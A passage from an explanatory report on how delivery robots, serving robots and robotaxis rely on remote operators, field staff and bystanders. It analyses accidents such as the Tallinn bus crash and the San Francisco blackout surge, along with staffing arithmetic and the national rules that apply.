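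Whether a four-minute wait is acceptable depends on where the robot is. A delivery robot can usually still complete its order after a wait, whereas visitors to the station robot walked away. Another Korean article by Jeon (2026) puts Baemin's average delivery time at about 25 minutes, so four more minutes makes an order noticeably late but does not ruin it. A robot that has stopped in the middle of a road needs help sooner. An average wait gives little information about such cases, and a control centre should answer them first, even if a robot stuck behind a parked bicycle then waits longer.

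The rate of requests can also rise again. Lim (2026), in *Baemin's delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own*, reports that the company plans to deliver to apartment doors in Seoul in 2027. The robots will then have to deal with lifts and locked entrances, and 20 robots may be too many for one operator until the software can handle them.

### The people who follow the robots

Baemin's figures count remote interventions, but in the two areas that Cheon and Shin studied, the companies also sent employees into the street to look after the robots. These field operators wore casual clothes and face masks to blend in with the crowd. They used smartphones and controllers to adjust the robots' routes and speed and to deal with technical faults. They drove the robots manually to their waiting positions in the morning and took them back to charge in the afternoon.

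The companies expected the robots' supervisors to stay out of sight. At the delivery point, the supervisors hid in nearby buildings and came out only if a customer had trouble collecting the order. Cheon and Shin call the result "staged autonomy". It also makes it harder for customers to get help, because a customer who can't open the lid doesn't know that somebody is standing behind a door a few metres away. The customer has to struggle long enough to be noticed, or give up.

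Cheon and Shin's *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a second paper on the same fieldwork, gives the numbers of robots and staff in the busier area. Two to five robots usually worked at a time, with one employee watching from a distance. Because the shops were inside a large mall, another employee moved the food by hand from an indoor robot to an outdoor one. Not counting remote operators, this was about the same ratio of staff to robots as Baemin had at launch, even though these robots had been running there for more than a year.

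Followers may not have been present all the time. A building manager in one of the areas said he knew it was a test day when he saw the young man walking behind the robot. Cheon and Shin do not name the companies, so their findings do not show that anyone follows Baemin's robots today. The Asia Business Daily's *Oh?* reported that control staff still accompanied an outdoor robot Baemin was testing at an apartment complex in Suwon in 2021. An outsider comparing fan-out between companies would have to ask about staff on the street as well as staff at screens.

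### Alerts for the shop staff

Restaurant and café staff also took on more work. A motorcycle courier walks in and picks up the bag, but with a robot the clerk has to acknowledge its arrival in an app, enter the preparation time, carry the food outside, load it and confirm when the delivery is complete. If an order doesn't fit, a courier can hang the drinks from the handlebars, but a clerk loading a robot has to split the order and summon another robot with an "SOS" button.

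The robot system also sends escalating alerts to shop clerks. One worker told Cheon and Shin that if nobody opened the robot's lid in time, the app kept beeping and then the shop got a call. The robot app was separate from the till system, so staff had to watch both. Another worker, alone at the counter, could not keep up with the alerts. To cope, several shops switched off robot orders at peak times, so the robots were unavailable when couriers were probably busiest.

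The dispatch software for the hospital robots described earlier had a similar problem. It sent robots when no worker was free to attend to them. That study could count the calls, but Cheon and Shin relied on interviews with owners and staff at 15 businesses. They did not time the work, so it is unclear how many minutes a robot order adds. Some owners accepted the extra effort because the robot brought publicity, and some liked not having to deal with couriers.

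Baemin has avoided most of this so far by delivering from its own shop, where its own staff presumably load the robots. The head of its robotics laboratory, Kim Byung-oh, told Jeon that a service that gave restaurant owners new work could hardly be called good, and that the company was testing this internally before expanding to restaurant food. Baemin's customers do part of the courier's job by coming down to the ground floor. Nearly 60% collect their order within a minute of the robot's arrival, but Kim said having to come down puts some people off ordering.

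### Passers-by who help

Help from strangers is the hardest kind to count. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, followed Starship robots through Milton Keynes and Northampton in England and recorded about 12 hours of video. In one recording, a passer-by stops to press the button at a pedestrian crossing for a robot, which then crosses by itself. If Starship measures autonomy by distance, the whole trip may count as autonomous, even though the robot could not press the button.

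Rojas describes a study of online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck delivery robot, and one of them kept walking beside it with both arms around it. People tend to film and upload unusual events, so the study shows what bystanders are willing to do but not how often they do it. Very few passers-by helped in the campus experiment by Yu and colleagues.

Pelikan and colleagues argue that such conspicuous help is only a small part of what happens. Most people in their videos gave the robots hardly any attention but made room for them. Cheon and Shin saw the same in Seoul, where the robots rarely moved aside for people. A robot sounded a horn or played a recorded message asking people to let it pass, and they did, but it drove silently around dogs, signs and parcels. A courier who worked along the route knew that two robots came by together at lunchtime, so he moved his cart out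 of the way beforehand.

Delivery robots depend on pedestrians stepping aside, which not everyone can do. A person with a walking frame may not be able to move quickly, and a blind person may not know which way to go. If the robot cannot get past and nobody moves, it needs an operator. The number of interventions therefore depends partly on how readily pedestrians move, so a fleet that needs little help in one district may need much more in another.

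Bystanders also cannot help with every robot. The Starship machines in the English videos weigh about 35 kilograms, so one adult can push one off a kerb. Baemin's latest model weighs a little under 100 kilograms, judging by Jeon's account of the speed limits that apply to it, and a passer-by who tried to free it could get hurt. With a heavy robot, it is safer to ask strangers for help that involves no lifting, such as moving a bicycle or pressing a crossing button.

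A company could find out how much physical help its robots receive from people. Wheels that turn while the motors are off are a sign that somebody is pushing the robot. If a robot has stood in front of an obstacle for several minutes and the obstacle then disappears from its cameras, somebody has probably moved the obstacle. Counting these events alongside remote interventions would show how often the robots complete deliveries without help.

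## Accidents in which the robot did not ask for help

At about six in the evening on Monday, 26 October 2026, a delivery robot drove onto a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. The driver of an approaching city bus braked hard, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured. The robot belonged to the delivery platform Bolt, but Starship Technologies had developed it and operated it. The robot did not call for help because it had classified the crossing as clear, and an operator who waits for such calls can't prevent this kind of accident.

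### A red light in Tallinn

The municipal transport company said the bus driver and other road users had noticed the robot approaching, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). So people at the junction could see something was wrong before the robot's software detected any problem.

Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, explained that it was dark and that an illuminated advertisement stood behind the traffic light. He also said that the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position, according to *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in The Machine Record's public register of robot incidents. The Chinese news portal iFeng (2026) reports that he added that the robot's light sensor had not worked properly.

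Software can often detect a faulty sensor and call an operator, as the railway station robot did when a touch sensor reacted for too long. Mistaking one traffic light for another is a different problem. If the Starship robot took a green light for vehicles as its own, it detected the light correctly but followed the wrong one. Starship's account doesn't suggest that the robot asked for help before it set off, and on that account nothing would have prompted it to.

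The two companies disagree about what happened next. *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (Kaper, 2026) reports that the bus's camera filmed the impact pushing the robot across the road. The robot left before the police arrived, according to *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026), a report for the Estonian public broadcaster ERR. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a transport official as saying, "The robot fled, if you can put it that way." The transport company said that leaving might be an offence, and one of its board members, Andrei Novikov, said the police would have to establish why the robot drove away.

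Starship denies that the robot fled. In iFeng's version of Aaviksoo's account, the robot stayed at the scene for about ten minutes and then contacted the support team, and it moved off the road. In The Machine Record's version, the robot's data showed that it went to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. Starship and the transport company could both be right about the timing if the police took longer than that to arrive. But the two versions leave it unclear when a person learned of the crash. In iFeng's version it was apparently ten minutes later, but in The Machine Record's, somebody may have moved the robot at once.

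Ten minutes would be a long time, because a collision is much easier to detect than a misread traffic light. The robot can detect a collision from a sudden jolt or an unexpected sideways movement, without understanding the scene. Every such event should alert an operator immediately. The operator could then have spoken to the bus driver, called an ambulance and kept the robot there until the police came.

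### A police cordon in Arizona

On 15 June 2026, police in Chandler, Arizona, sent a tactical team to a house while they investigated a possible weapons incident. Dot, a food delivery robot run by DoorDash, was on its way to a customer nearby. *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation*, which draws on the local station KPNX-TV, describes a video in which the robot keeps moving towards the cordon. Officers told it to turn round, but it did not respond. Witnesses saw the police set off a stun grenade at the house while the robot was in the area.

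No operator was at the scene, so the police had to contact DoorDash (Geo News, 2026). The company sent a technician, who took the robot away in a truck (Prada, 2026, *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene*). A remote operator may have been watching before the police contacted DoorDash, but if so, the operator did not turn the robot round when the officers asked.

In a statement that Natalie Moritz quotes on the legal website FindLaw, DoorDash said the robot "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting safely. This does not necessarily contradict the video, since the robot could have driven towards the cordon before stopping. The statement describes the robot's movements but not what the robot recognised. It may have recognised an officer waving and shouting only as a pedestrian in the way.

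If the robot did behave as designed, the design has a gap. Stopping makes sense for a pedestrian or a parked car, but a robot that stops beside an armed operation is still in the way, and somebody has to fetch it. Being ordered to leave should also trigger a request for help. The robot wouldn't have to understand every order, because flashing police lights or a person repeatedly blocking its path would be enough reason to show an operator the camera picture.

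Other delivery robots have got into similar situations. In April 2026, one stayed close to a police incident in Hollywood for about three minutes, until a man left on a stretcher (Futurism, 2026). A bystander complained that the police would have arrested him for standing that close.

Involving a remote operator does not always prevent mistakes. In 2022 a robot from Serve Robotics stopped at the police tape around a Hollywood high school, where officers were responding to a suspected shooting. Somebody lifted the tape and the robot drove through. Serve told the news site TechCrunch that a remote operator had decided to cross, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The operator may have taken the lifted tape as permission. Operators therefore need a rule for police cordons, such as turning the robot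 back unless the police have told the company that it may pass.

### A mobility scooter in West Hollywood

Mark Chaney, a therapist and disability advocate who has cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter on a pavement in West Hollywood on 12 September 2025 when he encountered a Serve robot. He filmed part of the encounter. He told ABC7 that the robot kept blocking him, and that when he got past, it cut in front of him and stopped, so that his scooter hit it. He said the robot then backed into him (*Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter*, 2025).

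Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025) quotes Serve as saying that the robot had come to a full stop after trying to give way. The entertainment site Soap Central reported that the company also denied that the robot had reversed and described the stop as a fail-safe, a state the robot enters when something goes wrong. The automated news digest Particle News reported that Serve blamed a wrong prediction of what the pedestrian would do and acknowledged a failure of its safety system.

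Both sides agree that the robot stopped in front of the scooter, but they disagree about whether it reversed. A record of its wheel movements could settle this. Their descriptions of the moments before the stop may both be accurate. A robot that predicts a person's path and tries to move out of it can block the person repeatedly, as when two people meeting in a corridor keep stepping aside in the same direction. To the rider, this looks like deliberate obstruction.

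The robot's software could have detected this misreading. If a robot changes direction several times within a few metres of the same person, its predictions are probably wrong, just as three sets of directions in a row suggested trouble at the railway station. But an operator alerted at that point needs several seconds to understand the scene, and by then the scooter may have hit the robot. It would be safer for the robot to stop at the edge of the pavement after its second change of direction, well before the person reaches it, and then alert the operator.

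Chaney told the television station KTLA that he would have fallen if he had been on crutches. A stop that is harmless for one person can therefore be dangerous for another, and a company that counts every stop as safe behaviour will not find the dangerous ones.

None of the reports establishes whether an operator was watching. The public learned of the collision from Chaney, whose video had more than 26 million views within two weeks and brought him both support and hateful attacks (Disability Scoop, *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy*, 2025). Serve promised to set up an accessibility council, according to Particle News.

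### A table, a bowl of soup and a pane of glass

On 28 September 2026, a police patrol robot in Goyang, South Korea, drove into a folding table in a station square and broke about 20 flowerpots. The robot had not recognised the lower part of the table as an obstacle (Kim Dong-hyun, 2026, in Korean). The table was there temporarily for a campaign to promote flowers and farm produce, so it would not have been on any map. The robot sends video to the police control room that handles emergency calls, but staff there presumably watch for crimes rather than obstacles in its path.

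The next accident may not have involved a misreading. On 14 November, a serving robot was carrying hot beef-rib soup along a corridor in a restaurant in Pocheon, also in South Korea. Security camera footage shows a young boy walking towards it, looking back briefly and colliding with it. The soup spilled on his arm and caused second-degree burns, according to The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026). His guardian says the boy was not running or playing, and argues that the robot should have had covers or guards and carried hot dishes lower down. The guardian is discussing compensation with the restaurant's insurer and is reportedly pursuing a criminal complaint.

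A robot in a corridor has no reason to ask an operator for help until a child turns his head, and a moment later it is too late for an operator to help. A speed limit would work whether or not the robot notices the child.

The third case shows why adding sensors may not be enough. In March 2026 a Serve robot crashed through the glass wall of a bus shelter in Chicago. The company said that all three of the robot's sensor systems had failed to detect the glass, according to the AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics delivery robot*. If a robot doesn't detect a wall, nothing prompts it to slow down or call for help. Within days, another company's robot hit a shelter in the same city. *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, points out that clean glass is harder to detect than dirty glass.

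404 Media's *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere* reported that the crash came a few weeks after a local politician refused to allow the robots in his district. A company can lose access to a district after an accident like this, even if nobody gets hurt.

### Why more requests would not be enough

A robot that is confident in a wrong reading of the scene carries on without asking for help. Having it ask at a lower level of uncertainty catches few of these mistakes, and conformal prediction doesn't identify which of the robot's confident readings are wrong.

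A hypothetical example shows how much an independent check can add. Suppose a fleet makes 50,000 road crossings a day and misreads one traffic light in 10,000. In half of those cases, the reading looks doubtful and the robot calls an operator. In the other half, two or three times a day, the robot crosses on red without calling anyone, though most of those crossings would be on empty roads.

Suppose the robot must also check for approaching vehicles, and this check misses one dangerous crossing in 100. If the two checks fail independently, both will fail at the same crossing only about once in 40 days. But darkness or rain might cause both to fail together. If the second check fails in a quarter of the cases where the robot has misread the light, both will fail between four and five times a week. A check that relies on a different kind of evidence is therefore more useful than another camera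 with the same weakness.

Starship's explanation of the Tallinn accident covers the traffic light but not what the robot detected of the bus. A radar or laser scanner can measure a vehicle's distance and speed whatever colour the light is. A robot that sees a green light but also detects a bus approaching at speed has good reason to wait and call an operator, because the evidence conflicts.

An operator could also approve every crossing. This would provide an independent check, since a person can tell an advertisement from a traffic light, but it would be expensive. At 20 seconds each, 50,000 crossings a day would take about 278 hours of work, or 35 eight-hour shifts. If the company required approval for only the most difficult 5% of crossings, two operators could handle them, although requests would still overlap at busy times.

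When Tallinn tried driverless shuttle buses in 2017, an official said that the software would stop the bus "if it has any doubts". After a close call, ERR's *No major incidents with driverless buses in first three days* reported that the software registered only the green light and could not give way to an emergency vehicle. A person on board had a stop button but did not use it.

### Safer routes and a number to call

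After the crash, Starship directed its robots away from the Tallinn junction while it investigated. Serve changed how its robots operated near bus shelters while it worked on an update. These restrictions are quick and do not depend on the robot recognising the danger. A company could also impose them before an accident, for example by having staff look at every crossing through the robot's cameras by day and by night before robots may use it alone. A night-time inspection might have revealed the lit advertisement in Tallinn.

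A route survey can't cover a folding table or a police operation that wasn't there when staff inspected the route. The company needs current information about these from outside sources. Police could send delivery companies the boundaries of a closed area, and event organisers could report a flower market. The robots would then avoid these places without having to recognise a cordon or a table.

The City of Tampere's *Driverless robot bus* (2026) describes several safeguards for the Finnish city's driverless buses. The buses follow a fixed route at low speed and stop automatically when they detect an obstacle or something abnormal. Staff monitor them remotely in real time, and passengers can call for assistance from inside. Passengers can call even when the bus hasn't detected a problem, which covers some of the cases that an automatic request would miss. Low speed is also important, since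 hard braking threw the passengers in Tallinn to the floor.

People outside the vehicle also need a way to reach the operator. A delivery robot could have a telephone number and an identification number in large print, and a button that connects directly to the operator. The person who answers must be able to see and stop that particular robot. A customer service line that opens a complaint would not help a police officer at a cordon. The button should be easy to find by touch, because a blind pedestrian can't read the number and someone steering a mobility scooter may not be able to make a phone call at the same time.

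Such a contact would probably have shortened the episode in Chandler, but it would have helped little in Tallinn, where the people who saw the robot coming had only moments to react. Bystanders would also press the button for fun, which would delay answers to real requests. The company could connect the call without stopping the robot and let the operator decide whether to stop it, except when the robot is touching somebody or the caller reports an injury.

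### When a person in control causes the harm

Police in Cologne, Germany, seized a humanoid robot in October 2026 after it allegedly touched a 16-year-old girl indecently and made sexually suggestive gestures towards her. Investigators were looking into whether two young people had deliberately controlled it, according to CBS News' *Robot allegedly used to grope teen girl seized by German police* (2026). If they had, requiring the robot to hand over to its operator would not have helped, because the operators would have been the ones misusing it.

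Operators can also cause harm by mistake. In July 2026, the remote operator of a taxi in Tallinn stopped at a red light and then drove through the junction, where a vehicle in a bus lane collided with the taxi. bne IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* reports that the taxi company, Bliq, said its systems had worked normally and attributed the crash to human error. Regulators required a safety driver inside each of these taxis, but this did not prevent the collision.

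Some limits should therefore apply to the operator as well as the software. A robot can be built not to drive fast towards a person, or to limit the force of its arms, whoever gives the command. The station robot's reflexes worked roughly like this. Such limits would not prevent every misuse, since an indecent touch can be gentle. A secure login and a record of each command would at least let investigators find out who was in control.

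Estonian law treats the remote operator of a taxi as its driver, with full responsibility for the vehicle. This makes it clear who is responsible when the operator makes a mistake. The rule is harder to apply when a robot crosses on red by itself while its operator is attending to other robots.

### What the rules require

Japan and South Korea both have national rules for robots on pavements. Japan amended its Road Traffic Act to create a category called remotely operated small vehicles, and South Korea amended its Intelligent Robots Act and its traffic law. The table gives the main requirements:

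| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | April 2023 | Autumn 2023 |
| Largest robot | 120 cm long, 70 cm wide and 120 cm high | 500 kg |
| Top speed | 6 km/h | 15 km/h, less for heavier robots |
| Before the robot starts work | The company notifies the prefecture's public safety commission at least a week ahead | The robot passes a safety certification with 16 tests |
| Other main requirement | An emergency stop device | Insurance |

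The Japanese category is for robots that somebody can control from a distance, though they may drive themselves most of the time. They must follow the rules for pedestrians and give way to people on foot. The Korean tests check whether a robot stays in its permitted area and uses pedestrian crossings correctly. They would reveal a robot that regularly ignores red lights, but an error like the one in Tallinn might appear only if the testers happened to choose a dark junction with an advertisement behind the signal.

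Korea's certification applies to outdoor robots, so the Pocheon serving robot would not have needed it. Neither country's main requirements specify how many robots one operator may supervise or how quickly the operator must answer. A company can therefore have a remote operator, as expected under the rules, and still leave a robot waiting several minutes at a busy time.

In 2017, San Francisco introduced stricter permits for testing delivery robots on pavements. They limited each company to three robots and the whole city to nine, set a top speed of 3 miles an hour and required a human operator within 30 feet. An operator that close can step in without waiting for the robot to call, whether to apologise to a scooter user, talk to a police officer or grab the robot. But the company then needs roughly one employee per robot, which removes most of the reason for using robots.

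In 2017, Virginia became the first US state to pass a law on delivery robots. The law required each robot to display its owner's name and contact details and an identification number. This helps people complain afterwards, but it does not guarantee that they can reach somebody who can stop the robot. Arizona's law on driverless cars goes further by requiring companies to give the police a plan that explains how to reach a support specialist while the vehicles are operating and how to remove a vehicle from the road. The same requirement for every delivery robot would have helped the officers in Chandler.

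ISO 31101, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for a safety management system in organisations that use service robots, such as hospitals and shopping centres. The organisation must assess the risks of its own service, assign responsibilities, train its staff, prepare for emergencies and learn from incidents. A restaurant that followed the standard would have to consider hazards such as hot soup and the presence of children before using the robot, even if the manufacturer had tested the machine well. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

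Incident reporting is the weakest part of these arrangements. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, but its order covers motor vehicles, which generally excludes pavement robots. For the Tallinn crash, The Machine Record cites four press reports and no document from a regulator or court. The public therefore has to work out what happened from statements by companies that may be liable.

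A useful report would use the robot's logs to show when it made its mistake, when it first asked for help and when an operator responded. In Tallinn, those times would show whether anyone at Starship knew about the injured passengers before the robot left.

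## Robotaxis that all asked for help at once

A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, is a service robot that carries its customer. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that robotaxis belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Unlike the robots in the accidents above, many of these cars had asked for help, but the requests came at about the same time and the remote staff could not keep up.

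### At a dark traffic light

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a Waymo blog post from the week of the power failure, explains that Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it had few cars. They had worked well in smaller power cuts.

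According to the timeline Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission, some traffic lights failed as early as noon, but the cars coped for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for help rose far above normal and answers slowed, so some cars stopped at junctions without working lights and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

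Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. The count includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion, so not every stop involved an unanswered request. Some accounts of a city hearing in March 2026, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and a Waymo spokesman told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, so the software could usually handle them.

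Passengers could do little to help. Waymo tells them to stay buckled in if a car can't continue, though they may get out if they think it best. They can call a support team, which also contacts them when the software detects an interrupted trip.

### What the remote assistants do

Waymo's assistants answer questions from the car, which drives itself, whereas a remote driver steers and brakes a vehicle from a distance. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), the assistants' tasks range from checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car can reject a suggestion. In one of the company's examples, the car waited for a cyclist to pass before following the suggested path.

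The assistants work from a shared pool rather than watching particular cars, and each usually answers a request within seconds. The cars often send requests even when they could go on alone, and they resolve the vast majority before anyone replies. Requesting help early makes sense while staff have time to spare, but it means that the system produces many needless requests by design.

A senior group in the United States, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions, the police and towing. If a car has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, the team can use a tool that comes close to remote driving to move it forward at 2 miles an hour and out of the way. As of February 2026, nobody had used this outside training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

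Waymo gave legislators these figures in February 2026:

| | Waymo's figure |
|---|---|
| Assistants on duty at any time | About 70, including the Event Response Team |
| Where they work | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, with about half the staff in each country |
| Cars | More than 3,000 |
| Average time from request to answer | "A matter of seconds" |
| Typical one-way signal delay | 0.15 seconds from US centres, 0.25 seconds from abroad |

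Waymo withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles as a trade secret, but these figures imply about 43 cars for each assistant on duty. Fewer than that are driving at any time, since some are always charging or parked. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to reveal how often their cars request help, so outsiders can't tell how close the staff are to their limit on an ordinary day.

The longer signal delay from the Philippines, which Markey's report criticises, hardly matters to a car waiting at a junction because it is only a tenth of a second. Waymo's director of product management told the city hearing that the assistants' location had played no part in the problems during the blackout. It matters more whether staff abroad know American traffic rules well enough. Waymo trains them on local US rules but requires only a Philippine driving licence.

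The car can reject bad advice, but this safeguard is also imperfect. Markey's report cites a case from a federal investigation in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave it wrong information. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that what matters is whether the car and the assistant are safe together, whatever the company calls the assistant.

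### The arithmetic of a surge

Suppose one operator serves 20 cars that together normally need 40 minutes of help an hour, like the 20 delivery robots in the earlier example. If a power failure makes requests five times as frequent, 200 minutes of work arrive each hour. The operator can do only 60, so the backlog grows by 140 minutes an hour. Even if power returned after an hour and requests fell to their normal rate, the operator would have only 20 spare minutes an hour and would need another seven hours to clear the backlog.

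In practice the queue would stop growing sooner, because waiting cars make no new requests, but most of the fleet would be stopped. If requests come at random and each takes about two minutes, about 14 of the 20 cars would be waiting for an answer at any time, and only five would be moving. On a normal day about one car would be waiting.

Sharing operators shortens ordinary waits but helps much less in a blackout. Suppose 50 operators share 1,000 cars, which is the same ratio. Ordinary requests would occupy about 33 operators on average, and fewer than one request in a hundred would have to wait, because some cars need less help while others need more. In a blackout, every car in the area needs more help at once. A fivefold rise across the fleet would need about 167 operators. If the blackout affected only a quarter of the cars, as it might in a company that serves several cities, the total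 work would still double, which is more than 50 operators could handle. A company can therefore have short waits for months and still have far too few staff for a blackout.

Waymo has not published the number of requests it received, but a rough calculation suggests that its staff could have handled the day's total. If all 7,000 crossings had each needed 20 seconds of an assistant's time, the work would have taken about 39 hours, or a little over half an hour for each of 70 assistants. The requests must have bunched together, taken much longer than usual or gone to only part of the staff. It is quite possible that only some of the staff received them, since the system sends a request only to an assistant with the right certificate. The traffic jams probably made matters worse, because a car stuck in one is harder to advise than a car at an empty junction.

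In an interview with Fortune (2025), Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and said the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He seems right about the slow answers, but the software was designed to make a car wait in the junction until an answer came.

### Fire crews on hold

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments, gives the city's account of the evening. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes many more went unrecorded because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

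Three incidents affected the fire department directly:

- At about 2:20 p.m., the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car in the way and had to move it to make room for other units.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Staff called Waymo at 5:28 and were still asking at 5:55 when somebody would come.
- A car blocked a unit on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher called Waymo at 5:43 p.m. and was still on hold ten minutes later.

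The first of these happened more than two and a half hours before requests surged, so a long queue probably does not explain it.

Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline was supposed to work when the cars could not resolve a problem themselves, but the surge that delayed answers to the cars also delayed answers to the dispatchers, according to a hearing summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA. Meanwhile, the dispatchers were handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

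Mayor Daniel Lurie resorted to texting Waymo's chief executive about the fire engine near Grant Avenue. He sent the message at 5:46 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The city says it had also needed a text from the mayor in June 2025, after five calls to the hotline achieved nothing. Texts from a mayor can help in an emergency, but they can't handle dozens of blocked streets, and other cities may not have a direct way to reach the chief executive.

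### Fewer questions or more staff

Waymo's main change was to reduce the number of requests. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, so cars there are less likely to send a request about each dark traffic light. Marking a region once can replace hundreds of identical answers. In the example with 20 cars, this would have to remove four in five requests to bring the operator's workload back to normal.

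If the car doesn't ask for confirmation, no human assistant checks the junction. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that assumes a four-way stop may drive off while an officer is holding it back. An assistant looking through the cameras might notice the officer. It would be safer for the car to skip the confirmation only when it detects nobody directing traffic, but this depends on the car recognising such people, which Waymo's cars did not always do properly.

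Reserve staff preserve the check but cost more. The table shows what extra operators would do for the 20 cars during the fivefold surge, and how little work they would have otherwise:

| Operators | Cars waiting for an answer during the surge | Share of time each operator is busy on a normal day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 67% |
| 2 | 8 | 33% |
| 3 | 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 1 | 17% |

Few companies would pay four people to do one person's work all year. They could instead train other employees to answer simple questions and call them in during a surge, if the company notices it early enough. Waymo now has an automatic alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights, but at the hearing its representative could not say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges.

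When there are too few staff to answer every car at once, the order in which they respond matters. Waymo told the hearing it had created a triage system. A car in front of a fire engine should come before one in a quiet side street, but the software needs information to distinguish them. At 5:32 p.m. and again five minutes later, the city messaged companies to avoid the area around the Grant Avenue fire, but a Waymo car still blocked the street. City departments asked for these messages to feed directly into Waymo's software, but the company would not commit to this at the hearing.

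Ranking requests by urgency alone may also put them in the wrong order. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free a less urgent car at the front before they can free the one behind it. An assistant who sees each car as a separate request can't easily tell which cars are blocking others, so somebody needs a map of the whole jam.

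### Clearing the road without an answer

A car could also limit how long it waits for an answer. The trucking company Aurora (2026) told Markey that if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. A robotaxi at a dark traffic light could wait 30 seconds, then cross cautiously if the junction is clear or park at the nearest free kerb. Crossing brings back the risk that the confirmation was meant to remove. Parking is safer, but in a traffic jam there may be no free kerb within reach, and somebody has to collect the cars later or clear them to drive again.

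It is easier to take cars off the road before they get stuck. Zoox, a rival robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available if necessary. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the surge began. Suspending it earlier would have lost fares and left people without a ride on a night when many needed one, but a small reduction would have achieved little. At five times the usual rate of requests, one operator can serve only six cars, so 14 of the 20 would have to come off the road. Those cars also need somewhere to go, and the power failure had affected some of Waymo's own facilities.

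When a car is in the way of emergency crews, firefighters first try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the remote staff can't move the car, they can release it so that a firefighter can drive it away. The city recorded at least four incidents that evening in which first responders moved cars, while Waymo knew of two.

Firefighters could save time if they could release a car without asking anyone, for instance with a coded key like those for lifts. They would still have to leave their work to drive it, and a lost or copied key would let a thief take the car with the passenger inside. A command that made the car drive itself to the kerb would take less of their time but would be just as easy to misuse. Neither would help if the car had no steering wheel and there was no room to pull over.

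California started by improving the telephone line. A state law passed in 2024 requires companies, from July 2026, to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds. To do this during a blackout, a company needs staff who work only on the hotline and can get the car the caller is reporting moved at once.

### The closed freeway

In November 2026, Waymo's cars had trouble on roads that people had already taken control of. On 5 November, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, while the highway patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so workers could clear debris, a Waymo car edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and paused. Officers closed the gap, and the car rejoined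 the queue, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones. Waymo said these incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it also paused freeway driving in other states.

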